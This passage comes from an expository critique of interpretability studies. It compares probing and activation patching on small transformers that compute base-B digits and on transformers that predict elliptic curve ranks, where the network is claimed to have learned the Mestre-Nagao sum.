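| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers run from 0 to 999 and the bases from 2 to 30. Nearly every number also has prompts for one position beyond its last digit, as in the third row, where the answer is 00. The network outputs every answer as two decimal characters.

The prompt for the second row is N 2 5 5 B 1 6 D 1 O, with one token per character. The network predicts the first character of the answer at the O and the second at the next token. These two tokens are the output positions. Before them, only the digit after the D, called the D token, comes late enough to receive information about all three inputs. If the network completes the stages before the output positions, it must do so at the D token. The result can then affect the answer only if the output positions attend to that token, so testing this one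 connection is enough to test the hypothesis.

The main networks have 10 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 384-dimensional activations. Each training example appeared in all six orders of its three inputs, so the networks had to use the labels N, B and D. The interventions used only the order shown here. The networks reached 99.83% accuracy on held-out prompts across three seeds, so failure to learn the task can't explain the results.

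### What the probes found

Darade and Thorat fitted linear regressions at every position and layer, using held-out examples. The probes reached an R² of 1.00 for B^D, 0.96 for the quotient and 0.94 for the answer. Training made B^D accessible in early layers at the D token and refined information about the quotient there later. The answer became decodable in late layers at the output positions. This is the order expected from the staged algorithm.

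A linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D explained much less of the variance, so the probes were not simply reading copies of the inputs. But some of the intermediates were already highly decodable in untrained copies of the networks. Darade and Thorat therefore measured how much of the remaining gap training had closed:

$$\Delta^+ = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{R^2_{\text{trained}} - R^2_{\text{untrained}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{untrained}}}\right)$$

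For example, if a probe scores 0.80 on the untrained copy and 0.95 on the trained network, training has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons because some effects are large relative to chance but not relative to a randomised network.

One likely reason the probes found powers of 16 even with random weights is that they had few different powers to learn. The held-out data contain ten bases, most of which allow only four digit positions, so there are roughly 40 to 60 combinations of base and position. If random layers give each combination a recognisable activation, a regression with 384 weights can learn which power belongs to which combination. The cross-validation shuffled individual examples, so the same combinations appeared in the probe's training and test data. Holding out whole bases from the probe's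 training data would show whether it had learned more than these pairings.

The R² of 0.96 for the quotient is also weak evidence that the activations contain quotients such as the 15 in 255/16. When D is 0, the quotient is N itself and can be as large as 999. In base 16, it is below 63 for every other value of D. Predicting N when D is 0 and 12.2 otherwise would give an R² of 0.997 in base 16 without any division. Scoring the probe separately for each value of D would be a better test.

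The probe for the answer is the least informative, because it finds the answer at positions where the network is about to output it.

### Blocking one connection

Darade and Thorat tested where the output positions needed the D token by blocking attention from those positions to the token in more and more layers. The forward sweep blocked layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on to layer 9. The reverse sweep began with layer 9 and added earlier layers one at a time.

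The sweeps test different things. If blocking just the first layers lowers accuracy, later layers cannot make up for the missing information. If accuracy stays high with many late layers blocked, the network has already obtained that information in earlier layers. The early layers were especially influential. In a companion network with five layers, blocking only layers 0 and 1 lowered accuracy from 99.89% to 64.46%, even though the output positions could still attend to the D token in the other three layers.

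The right baseline for these accuracies is the score from always answering 00, which would be correct for about 30% of prompts in base 16 because so many of them ask for a position beyond the last digit.

The sweeps are consistent with both the staged algorithm and its alternatives. Any network needs information about which digit to report, and blocking the D token removes that information along with any quotient stored there.

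### Replacing what the connection carries

Patching can separate the two. Darade and Thorat had the output positions attend to a donor run's keys and values for the D token and left everything else in the recipient run unchanged.

They first did this in layer 1 alone, using donors with the same number and base as the recipient but a different requested digit. In the five-layer network, 63.43% of answers changed to the donor's and 21.42% stayed the recipient's. One layer of this connection has a large effect but doesn't account for everything.

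They then replaced the keys and values in all layers, using donors that differed from the recipient only in N, only in B or only in D. The recipient in the table is 255 in base 16 with D = 1, and its answer is 15. The table shows what the patched network should answer for one donor of each kind, depending on what the output positions take from the D token.

| Information taken from the D token | Donor with N = 100 | Donor with B = 10 | Donor with D = 2 |
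|---|---|---|---|
| Only D | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| The power B^D | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| The quotient, rounded down | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| The finished answer | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The 9 comes from combining the donor's base with the recipient's. Dividing by the donor's power, 10, gives a quotient of 25, and dividing 25 by the recipient's base, 16, leaves a remainder of 9. Donors that differ only in D cannot separate the hypotheses, because the prediction in all four rows is the donor's answer.

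In the experiment, donors that differed only in N or only in B changed no answers, while donors that differed only in D changed 99.84% of answers to the donor's. This matches the first row. The five-layer network gave almost the same result, with 99.87% for donors that differed only in D.

The result rules out the staged route through the D token. A probe can recover the donor's power and quotient, at least approximately, from the patched-in activations, yet the network answered as if only D had come from the donor. No other prompt token could have supplied the quotient, because the D token is the only one where all three inputs can be combined.

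The experiment measured only whether the complete answer changed, so the patches could have shifted the logits undetected. The quotient may therefore still contribute slightly, but it can't be what normally determines the answer, because patching in a wrong quotient would then have produced at least some wrong answers.

### The routes for N, B and D

A search for a sparse circuit, working backwards from the output positions, gave a broader picture of how the inputs reach the answer. For each earlier token, Darade and Thorat blocked attention to it in layer 0, then in layers 0 and 1, and so on, and measured the loss of accuracy. They kept a connection if the first noticeable loss exceeded 2 percentage points, and extended it to deeper layers as long as each brought a further loss of more than a fifth of the first. They then treated every token they kept as a new destination and searched for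 the tokens that supplied it.

There are 55 possible connections between tokens, counting each pair once regardless of layer. The circuit that Darade and Thorat describe as shared has 17 of them. With the other connections into the circuit's tokens blocked, the networks still answered 93.40% of held-out prompts correctly. The circuit contains mostly separate routes for N, B and D, which meet only at the output positions. Darade and Thorat repeated the search with nine combinations of thresholds on each seed and found little sign that the pattern depended on a particular choice.

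The circuit is sufficient for most answers, but it leaves about 6 percentage points of accuracy unexplained, and Darade and Thorat don't claim that it is the smallest or the only one. The circuit is consistent with the patching experiment about what comes from the D token. It also shows how N and B reach the output, which patching the D token could not show.

Mamidanna and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Llama-3-8B on sums of three numbers. They restricted the model so that only the last token could combine information from different numbers. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model solved, so the model doesn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier token. As with the base-digit networks, this shows where the numbers are combined, but not how.

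### What the output positions may compute

The output positions receive N, B and D and have up to ten layers to combine them. They might follow the closed formula by computing B^D, dividing N by it and taking the remainder, or they might use other arithmetic or rules for particular bases. Darade and Thorat did not break down this part of the network, and they state that their result does not rule out that it computes the closed formula.

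A further patching experiment could address the question. It could keep the same recipient, 255 in base 16 with D = 1, and use 100 in base 10 with D = 1 as the donor. The donor's power and quotient are both 10, and its answer is 0. A researcher could look for directions at the output positions that carry one of these quantities and replace only those. The network should output 9 if the directions carry the power, 10 if they carry the quotient and 0 if they carry the answer. Importing only N would give 6, and importing only B would give 5.

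The training method may also have encouraged the networks to combine the inputs late. In four of the six orders used in training, the D token comes before N or B, so it can't receive both. Combining everything at the output positions works for every order. A network that always sees D last might well use the D token differently. We can't test this with the five-layer network, because Darade and Thorat trained it on all six orders too.

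The three main seeds agreed closely, but another seed could produce a different mechanism. Darade and Thorat call their 95% intervals descriptive, and computed them by repeatedly drawing three values, with replacement, from the three seeds' results. One draw in 27, or 3.7%, consists of the lowest value three times, and the same is true of the highest. Because a 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% of draws at each end, it runs from the lowest seed's result to the highest. The task is also small, with fewer than 30,000 pairs of number and base, and other arithmetic tasks might not give the same result.

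### Why an unused quantity might be decodable

The quotient seems to be decodable at a place where the network doesn't use it, like nesting depth in the bracket networks of Sharma and colleagues. Darade and Thorat suggest that this may happen because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Weights that help the output positions combine N, B and D also act on the D token, where they may produce related quantities that no later computation uses.

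Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied this effect in general. They distinguish three ways training can produce a feature at a given position. The feature may help predict the next token there, it may help prediction at a later position that attends to this one, or it may arise because the weights are useful elsewhere. They call the third way circuit sharing.

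To separate these influences, they trained some models with different weights for the first and second halves of the sequence, and in others they stopped the training signal from passing between positions. In two toy tasks, probes were much worse at recovering features that were not yet needed when both restrictions applied.

They also traced the training of a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that did not affect the next legal moves, shared weights had the largest estimated influence on how well the network represented the square (95% interval 2.9 to 9.9). The interval for usefulness at later positions was 0.6 to 3.1, and the interval for usefulness at the current position included zero.

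If circuit sharing explains the quotient at the D token, the network probably computes something like a quotient at the output positions, where it would be useful. The unused quotient would then be indirect evidence for the computation that patching did not reveal at the D token. This is a conjecture, since untrained weights already make some of the intermediates decodable. Training the base-digit network with separate weights for the prompt and the output positions would test it. If the conjecture is right, the quotient should become harder to decode at the D token while accuracy stays high.

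### When the methods agree, and the reverse mismatch

Probes and patches can also support the same account. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model sequences whose numbers never repeat but whose differences do. One example ends in 444, 450, a difference of 6. Earlier in that sequence, the numbers 411, 417, 409 show a difference of 6 followed by one of −8, so the next number should be 442.

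Linear probes recovered the earlier difference at the token 409, with an R² above 0.8 after the first few layers. The researchers then took a sequence containing only 100s and patched in the activations at that token, together with the last token's queries so that the model would attend to the right place. If the model retrieves the difference and adds it to the last number, it should favour 92, which is not the answer to either original sequence. The probability of such answers rose clearly when the patch began around layer 14. The test used only 100 sequences that the model had completed correctly, so it doesn't show how the model handles those it gets wrong.

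The opposite mismatch can also occur. A 2025 study examined vision transformers fine-tuned to count objects in images. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares and treats each as a token. It usually also has a class token, which collects information for the final prediction. The researchers patched activations between pairs of images and trained linear probes to predict the count.

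| Site | Probe for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | weak | strong |
| Object tokens, final layer | accurate | none |
| Class token, middle layers | becomes accurate | little |
| Class token, final layers | accurate | strong |

The second and third rows resemble the base-digit result because the count is decodable where changing it has little effect. In the final layer, this may simply reflect the architecture. If the prediction comes from the class token, object tokens cannot affect it after the last attention step.

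The first row shows the opposite case. Each object token may encode only that an object is present, with the network adding these up later. Removing one object from an image of five would then change the answer, although no single token contains the number 5. A researcher who used probes to decide where to patch would have missed these tokens.

A probe may also score poorly because it is the wrong type or has too little training data. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, probed for counts from 1 to 9 in four models that process both images and text. A linear probe that predicted the count as a single number did poorly, especially in later layers, whereas linear classifiers with a separate output for each count worked well on the same activations. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that probes trained on about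 80 objects gave low scores for counts, and that scores for one type of probe were still rising at 800. A classifier, more training images and a probe that reads all the object tokens together would be worth trying before concluding that middle-layer object tokens influence the count without encoding it.

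## A worked study of elliptic curve ranks, where attention and patching disagree

Konda trained fifty small transformers to predict the rank of an elliptic curve. After studying them with attention analysis, probing and patching, Konda concluded that they had learned the Mestre-Nagao sum, a known formula from number theory. Attention analysis and patching identified different inputs as the most important.

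### Rank, traces and the Mestre-Nagao sum

The curve y² = x³ − 2 has the solution (3, 5). The tangent at that point meets the curve once more, at x = 129/100, which gives a second solution in fractions. Steps like this produce infinitely many solutions, and every rational solution of this equation comes from (3, 5), so the curve has rank 1. The curve y² = x³ + 1 has only five rational solutions, such as (2, 3), and its rank is 0. Curves of higher rank need more starting points. There is no known general algorithm for computing the rank.

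Traces of Frobenius (for most primes, p minus the number of solutions modulo p) are much easier to compute. In 1965, Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectured that curves with many rational solutions also tend to have many solutions modulo primes, which makes their traces more negative. In the form given by Kim and Murty (2021), in *From the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture to Nagao's conjecture*, a curve of rank r should satisfy

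$$\prod_{p<x} \frac{p+1-a_p}{p} \sim C\,(\log x)^r$$

where C depends on the curve and the product skips a few exceptional primes. The Mestre-Nagao sum uses the same idea to estimate the rank:

$$S(B) = \sum_{p<B} \frac{\log p}{p\,\log B}\; a_p$$

Kim and Murty proved that if S(B) approaches a limit as B grows, the limit is ½ for curves of rank 0 and −½ for curves of rank 1. The ½ comes from the squares of primes. In the full series behind the formula, each square contributes (a_p² − 2p) log p / p². Since a_p² is about p on average, these terms add up to roughly −½ log B, and the sum over primes must offset them. For small B, the sums for rank 0 and rank 1 curves overlap, so the formula is only a heuristic.

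### Data, networks and accuracy

Konda used 62,298 curves with conductors up to 10,000, of which 30,427 have rank 0 and 31,871 have rank 1. The network receives the numbers a₁ to a₁₂₈, each divided by 2√n, but not the conductor. Only 31 of the 128 positions are prime. Each of the network's two layers has four heads and 512 MLP neurons. A class token in front of the sequence collects information, and its final activation determines the prediction.

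Across the 50 seeds, accuracy averaged 98.7% on rank 0 curves and 99.5% on rank 1 curves. Some of the test curves were familiar, because different curves can have exactly the same traces. Such curves are called isogenous and always have the same rank. Others have a probable twist in the training data, the kind of relative that misled earlier work on predicting traces, as Babei, Shah and Kebe showed. Konda reports accuracy separately for each group, using the network whose predictions were most typical of the fifty:

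| Closest relative in the training data | Share of test curves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Curve with identical traces | 60.4% | 99.7% |
| Probable twist | 23.5% | 98.9% |
| Neither | 16.1% | 98.9% |

The network may make fewer errors in the first row because it memorised duplicates, but the last row shows that it does not need related curves. A lookup program based on twists got only 50.4% right, because twists of the same curve can have different ranks.

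Any two of the fifty networks agree on at least 98.8% of curves, but this is only slightly above the minimum possible given their accuracy. Two networks that are each right 99.1% of the time must agree on at least 98.2% of curves, even if they never make the same mistake. But the average agreement of 99.2% implies that two networks typically share about half of their errors, so some curves seem to be hard for all of them.

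### Attention to primes

In 198 of the 200 first-layer heads, the class token gives prime positions more weight on average than composite ones. Averaged over a network's four heads, the ratio of prime to composite weight ranges from 2.1 to 50, with a median of 6.5. According to Konda, this is because composite positions mostly repeat information, as in a₂₆ = a₂a₁₃.

Primes are also more common among small numbers, which could explain part of the ratio. Weights that fell off as 1/n, whether or not n is prime, would give a ratio of 2.2. That is enough to explain the ratio for the least selective network but not for the typical one, so a general preference for primes is a sound conclusion. The preference also holds for every seed.

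Attention weights for individual primes are harder to interpret. In the first-layer head for which Konda gives figures, a₁₁ receives the most weight, 0.101, followed by a₁₃ with 0.095. The weight on a₃₁ is below 0.01, which Konda calls near zero, but uniform attention over the 129 positions would give each one 0.008. Any of the layer's three other heads could attend to a₃₁.

### A probe for the L-value

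Number theorists combine a curve's traces into its L-function,

$$L(E,s) = \prod_p \frac{1}{1 - a_p p^{-s} + p^{1-2s}}$$

with simpler factors at the primes that divide the conductor. The value L(E,1) is zero for curves of rank 1 and positive for curves of rank 0. Konda trained a linear probe to predict log L(E,1) for rank 0 test curves from the class token's final activation. The average R² over the fifty networks was 0.944, and it rose to 0.962 after Konda removed the effect of the conductor. A transformer trained directly on log L(E,1) reached 0.953. Konda concludes that the rank networks implicitly learn a nearly complete approximation of the L-value.

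This conclusion needs a comparison with the raw inputs, because the target is close to a linear function of them. At s = 1, the factor for p is p/(p + 1 − a_p), so the logarithm of the product is a sum with one term per prime. Kazalicki and Vlah (2022) note this for a closely related sum in *Ranks of elliptic curves and deep neural networks*. Each term is nearly linear in a_p. The curvature is greatest at p = 2, where a_p can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 and the term is −0.92, −0.69, −0.41, 0 or 0.69, respectively. Even there, a straight line explains about 95% of the variance if the five values of a_p are equally common.

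The product over primes up to 127 leaves out all larger primes, but a standard formula for rank 0 curves avoids this problem:

$$L(E,1) = 2\sum_{n\ge 1} \frac{a_n}{n}\, e^{-2\pi n/\sqrt{N}}$$

The conductor N is at most 10,000 in these data, so by n = 128 the exponential factor is 0.0003 or less, and the remaining terms hardly matter. For a fixed conductor, L(E,1) is therefore almost exactly a weighted sum of the network's 128 inputs.

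A linear regression on those inputs would probably do well too, though taking the logarithm and mixing conductors would make it somewhat less accurate. Konda reports neither such a regression nor a probe of an untrained network. The R² of 0.944 would be good evidence that the network had computed something like the L-value if the raw inputs gave 0.6, but very little evidence if they gave 0.93.

Konda also found little or no sign of other quantities related to the rank and considers this expected, because finitely many traces do not determine them. That explanation is doubtful for at least one of them, the size of the torsion subgroup, which counts the solutions that do not generate infinitely many others. *Machine-Learning Arithmetic Curves* (He, Lee and Oliver, 2020) reports 99.97% accuracy in distinguishing torsion subgroups of size 1 from those of size 2 using 500 traces. A torsion subgroup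 of size 2 makes nearly all the traces even, a pattern that a linear probe may miss and that a network predicting rank may not preserve.

### Where the patches disagree with attention

For the patching experiment, Konda copied activations from rank 0 curves into runs on rank 1 curves, one position at a time, and averaged the normalised effect over 200 pairs. The table lists the ten positions with the largest effects, plus a₁₁.

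| Position | Effect of patching | Attention weight in the head shown |
|---|---|---|
| a₃₁ | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| a₁₃ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| a₁₉ | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| a₇ | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| a₄₇ | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| a₁₇ | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| a₉ | 0.016 | negligible |
| a₂₆ | 0.015 | negligible |
| a₂₅ | 0.015 | negligible |
| a₅ | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| a₁₁ | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Konda sees this as another case of Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights are unreliable as explanations. But the two columns may measure different things. Konda describes the patched site only as the residual stream at a given layer and position. If the first-layer patch comes before attention, it replaces one input. If it comes afterwards, the head in the table has already passed information from the recipient's a₁₁ to the class token, and the patch does not change that information. A trace that the network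 uses early and heavily could then have a small patching effect.

Patching at the second layer had an effect only at the class token. This doesn't settle the question, because if the patch was applied after that layer, the same would be true of any network that takes its answer from the class token.

### What patching should show

Suppose the patch does replace a single input. Konda does not calculate what effects to expect if the network only computes the Mestre-Nagao sum. The following estimate is not Konda's and comes from no published source. If g_p is the average difference in a_p between rank 0 and rank 1 curves, the expected effect of replacing a_p is its share of the total difference between the sums:

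$$\text{share}_p = \frac{g_p \log p / p}{\sum_{q \le 127} g_q \log q / q}$$

If the gap g_p is the same at every prime, which is the simplest assumption, the shares depend only on the weights. These are 0.111 for p = 31 and 0.218 for p = 11, and they add up to 3.63 over the 31 primes. The expected effect is then about 3% for a₃₁ and 6% for a₁₁, so a measured effect below 1% for a₁₁ would be surprising.

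But the gaps are not equal. He, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves*, averaged the traces of curves with the same rank and similar conductors. As p grows, the averages rise and fall in waves, and the waves for rank 0 and rank 1 mirror each other. The curves they fitted for conductors between 5,000 and 6,000 put the gap at 0.73 for p = 11 and 1.46 for p = 31. Bujanović, Kazalicki and Novak (2024), in *Murmurations of Mestre-Nagao sums*, use a theoretical formula in which the gap grows roughly as √p for small primes. Either correction nearly removes the expected advantage of a₁₁:

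| Assumed gap between the ranks | a₁₁ | a₁₃ | a₃₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal at all primes | 6.0% | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| Proportional to √p | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Fitted curves, conductors 5,000 to 6,000 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Measured effect | below 1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

The measured effects also have a sizeable sampling error, roughly 2 percentage points. Traces at p vary between curves with a standard deviation of about √p, so the difference between two random curves at p = 31 has a standard deviation of about √62, or 7.9. Multiplying by the weight of 0.111 gives 0.87. With the fitted gaps, the weighted sums for the two ranks differ by 4.3 on average. Dividing 0.87 by 4.3 gives a standard deviation of about 0.20 for the effect in a single pair, so the average over 200 pairs has a standard error of 0.20/√200, or 1.4 percentage points. For a₁₁ it is 1.7 points. The total difference also varies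 from pair to pair, which adds to these errors.

The ten largest effects run from 1.4% to 3.4%, a range no wider than the error on a single effect, so their order could easily change with another 200 pairs. The low value for a₁₁ is at most about two standard errors below the estimates that allow for unequal gaps, which is unremarkable for one prime out of 31. Babei and colleagues also had trouble ranking primes when they predicted traces. Small primes stood out when the team divided each trace by √q, but not when it gave the network a separate input for each possible value.

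### What the small effects do show

The size of the effects is more informative than their order. If the network's output were a weighted sum of the prime traces, the effects at the 31 primes would add up to 100% in every pair, regardless of sampling error. The seven primes among the top ten contribute 15.4%. Each of the other 24 contributes at most 1.4%, so the total is at most 49%. If the patches replaced inputs, a plain Mestre-Nagao sum therefore cannot describe the whole network.

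Thresholds are a likely reason. The recipients are rank 1 curves, for which most of the neurons Konda identifies are nearly inactive. Replacing one trace may not push such a neuron over its threshold, even though replacing all of them would. This resembles an AND gate, where restoring one site at a time reveals little. Patching from rank 1 curves into rank 0 curves, where these neurons are active, might give larger and clearer effects, but Konda patched only in the other direction.

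Patching the composite positions a₉, a₂₅ and a₂₆ would have exactly zero effect if the network did not use them. Two of these, a₉ and a₂₅, contain information that the prime traces lack. Normally a₉ = a₃² − 3, but if 3 divides the conductor then a₉ = a₃², so a₃ and a₉ together determine whether 3 divides the conductor. Likewise, a₅ and a₂₅ determine whether 5 does.

If the network uses composite positions, patching one prime at a time is also biased against small primes, because it leaves more of their multiples out of date (ten for a₁₁ and eight for a₁₃, but only three for a₃₁). Testing more pairs would not correct this bias. A better patch would replace a prime's trace and recompute its multiples, for instance by setting a₂₆ to the recipient's a₂ times the donor's a₁₃.

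### Twenty neurons and their readout

Konda used direct logit attribution, which measures what each component adds directly to the output, and found that the second layer's MLP contributed 3.2 times as much on average as the first layer's. Konda then scored each of the second-layer MLP's 512 neurons by the difference between its average activations for the two ranks, relative to the spread of its activations, and selected the 20 highest-scoring neurons.

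A logistic regression trained on these 20 activations reached an AUROC of 0.992. AUROC is the probability that a random rank 0 curve gets a higher score than a random rank 1 curve, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Konda calls the 20 neurons a sufficient circuit. But the regression is a new classifier, so its success shows that the rank can be decoded from these neurons, not that the network can predict the rank using them alone.

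Testing that would require ablating the other 492 neurons while keeping the network's own output weights. Konda reports ablating only one neuron, which shifted the logit difference by 0.026, and reports no comparison with 20 random neurons. The whole network has an AUROC of at least 0.999, so the regression on 20 neurons puts at least eight times as many pairs in the wrong order as the network does.

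Konda also argues that the network's readout makes poor use of its neurons. This time Konda ranks the neurons by their weight in the readout. Together, the five with the largest weights did no better than chance, adding neuron 199 raised the AUROC to 0.883, and the top 20 reached 0.956. The abstract compares 0.956 with 0.992 and attributes both figures to "the same neurons". But the two rankings select different neurons. None of the ten with the largest readout weights is among the 100 that best separate the ranks.

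The comparison therefore changes both the neurons and the readout, so it doesn't show that the network wastes information in the circuit. The two curves meet at about 200 neurons, and the complete readout is almost perfect. Applying the network's own weights to the original 20 neurons would be a fairer test.

Seventeen of these neurons respond more to rank 0 curves, and three respond more to rank 1 curves. Together, the 20 neurons add an average of 9.71 to the logit difference in favour of rank 0 when the curve has rank 0, and 1.19 when it has rank 1. Even the three that respond more to rank 1 curves push the output slightly towards rank 0. The network seems to predict rank 1 unless support for rank 0 is strong, so another part of it, perhaps a constant term, must make rank 1 the default.

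### How specific the match is

To find out what the neurons compute, Konda fitted each one's value before the nonlinearity as a weighted sum of the 31 prime traces. These fits explained 81% to 89% of the variance. For three of the five most discriminating neurons, the fitted weights had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.997 with the Mestre-Nagao weights. For the other two, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.65.

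A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the weights. Since log p/p decreases from p = 3 onwards, almost any weights that shrink as p grows will score close to 1. The weights 1/p, for example, would score 0.9996. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which also depends on the sizes of the weights, was 0.952 for neuron 99, Konda's main example. Over these primes, a different simple rule, 1/√p, has a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with log p/p, so it matches the formula more closely than neuron 99 does.

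One piece of evidence for the formula is that neuron 99 correlates most strongly with a₇. Because a_p varies by about √p, its contribution to a Mestre-Nagao sum varies by about log p/√p, which is largest at p = 7. If the weights were 1/p instead of log p/p, the strongest correlation should be with a₂.

Logistic regression, a much simpler model with no hidden neurons, learns similar weights. He and colleagues published the weights of one that uses ten traces to separate curves of rank 0 or 1 from those of higher rank, which is a slightly different rank task. The correlation between these weights and (log p)/p, calculated from the published values, is 0.996, and the weight for 3 is slightly larger than the weight for 2, as in the formula.

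Bujanović, Kazalicki and Vlah (2025), in *Improving elliptic curve rank classification using multi-value and learned Mestre-Nagao sums*, trained a network to find the best weights for primes up to 100,000. It scored 0.728, and the standard weights scored 0.712, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The standard formula is evidently close to the best weighted sum available, so any successful method that learns such a sum should arrive at a similar one.

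In *Murmurations, Mestre-Nagao sums, and convolutional neural networks for elliptic curves*, Bieri, Costa and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in a convolutional network. They measured how sensitive the network's output was to each trace. Early in training, these sensitivities followed the waves in the average traces. For conductors up to 10,000, the sensitivities later resembled the Mestre-Nagao weights.

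### What survives

The finding that some neurons compute a weighted sum of the traces, with declining weights, is well supported because the fits predict most of the variation in those neurons directly from the inputs. However, Konda checked attention and the L-value probe in all fifty networks but reports the neuron analysis only for the most typical one.

The Mestre-Nagao sum alone does not explain the networks' accuracy. Konda gives an AUROC of 0.95 for the sum and cites Bieri and colleagues, but the September 2026 version of their paper reports accuracies, not AUROCs. If the 0.95 figure is right and the sums for the two ranks follow bell curves of equal width, a simple threshold would classify about 88% of curves correctly, compared with 99% for the network.

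Better weights don't seem to close this gap either. For conductors up to 10,000, He, Lee and Oliver reached 97.7% accuracy with logistic regression on 100 traces and 99.1% on 300. Konda's network reaches 98.9% on curves without relatives in training, although it receives the traces of only 31 primes. It probably combines several thresholded sums and may also use information about the conductor from composite positions.

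Konda's regressions can't test the second possibility because they include only prime positions. Fitting the same neurons to all 128 inputs would test it, because a Mestre-Nagao sum gives composite positions no weight, whereas the series for L(E,1) does give them weight. At a conductor of 10,000, the series gives a₂₆ about 22% of the weight of a₁₃, and less at smaller conductors.
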